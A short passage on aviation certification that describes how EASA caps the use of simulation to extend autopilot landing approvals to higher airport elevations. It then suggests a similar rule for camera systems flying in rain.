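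Even for autopilots, EASA limits how far simulation may extend beyond flight tests. A manufacturer that has demonstrated landings at an airport elevation of 5,000 ft may use simulation to extend the approval to 8,000 ft. The permitted extension shrinks with elevation and reaches zero at 11,000 ft. A similar rule for cameras might let a developer who has tested the system in light rain simulate moderate rain, but regulators would first need paired flights to learn how quickly the simulation becomes unreliable as rain gets heavier.
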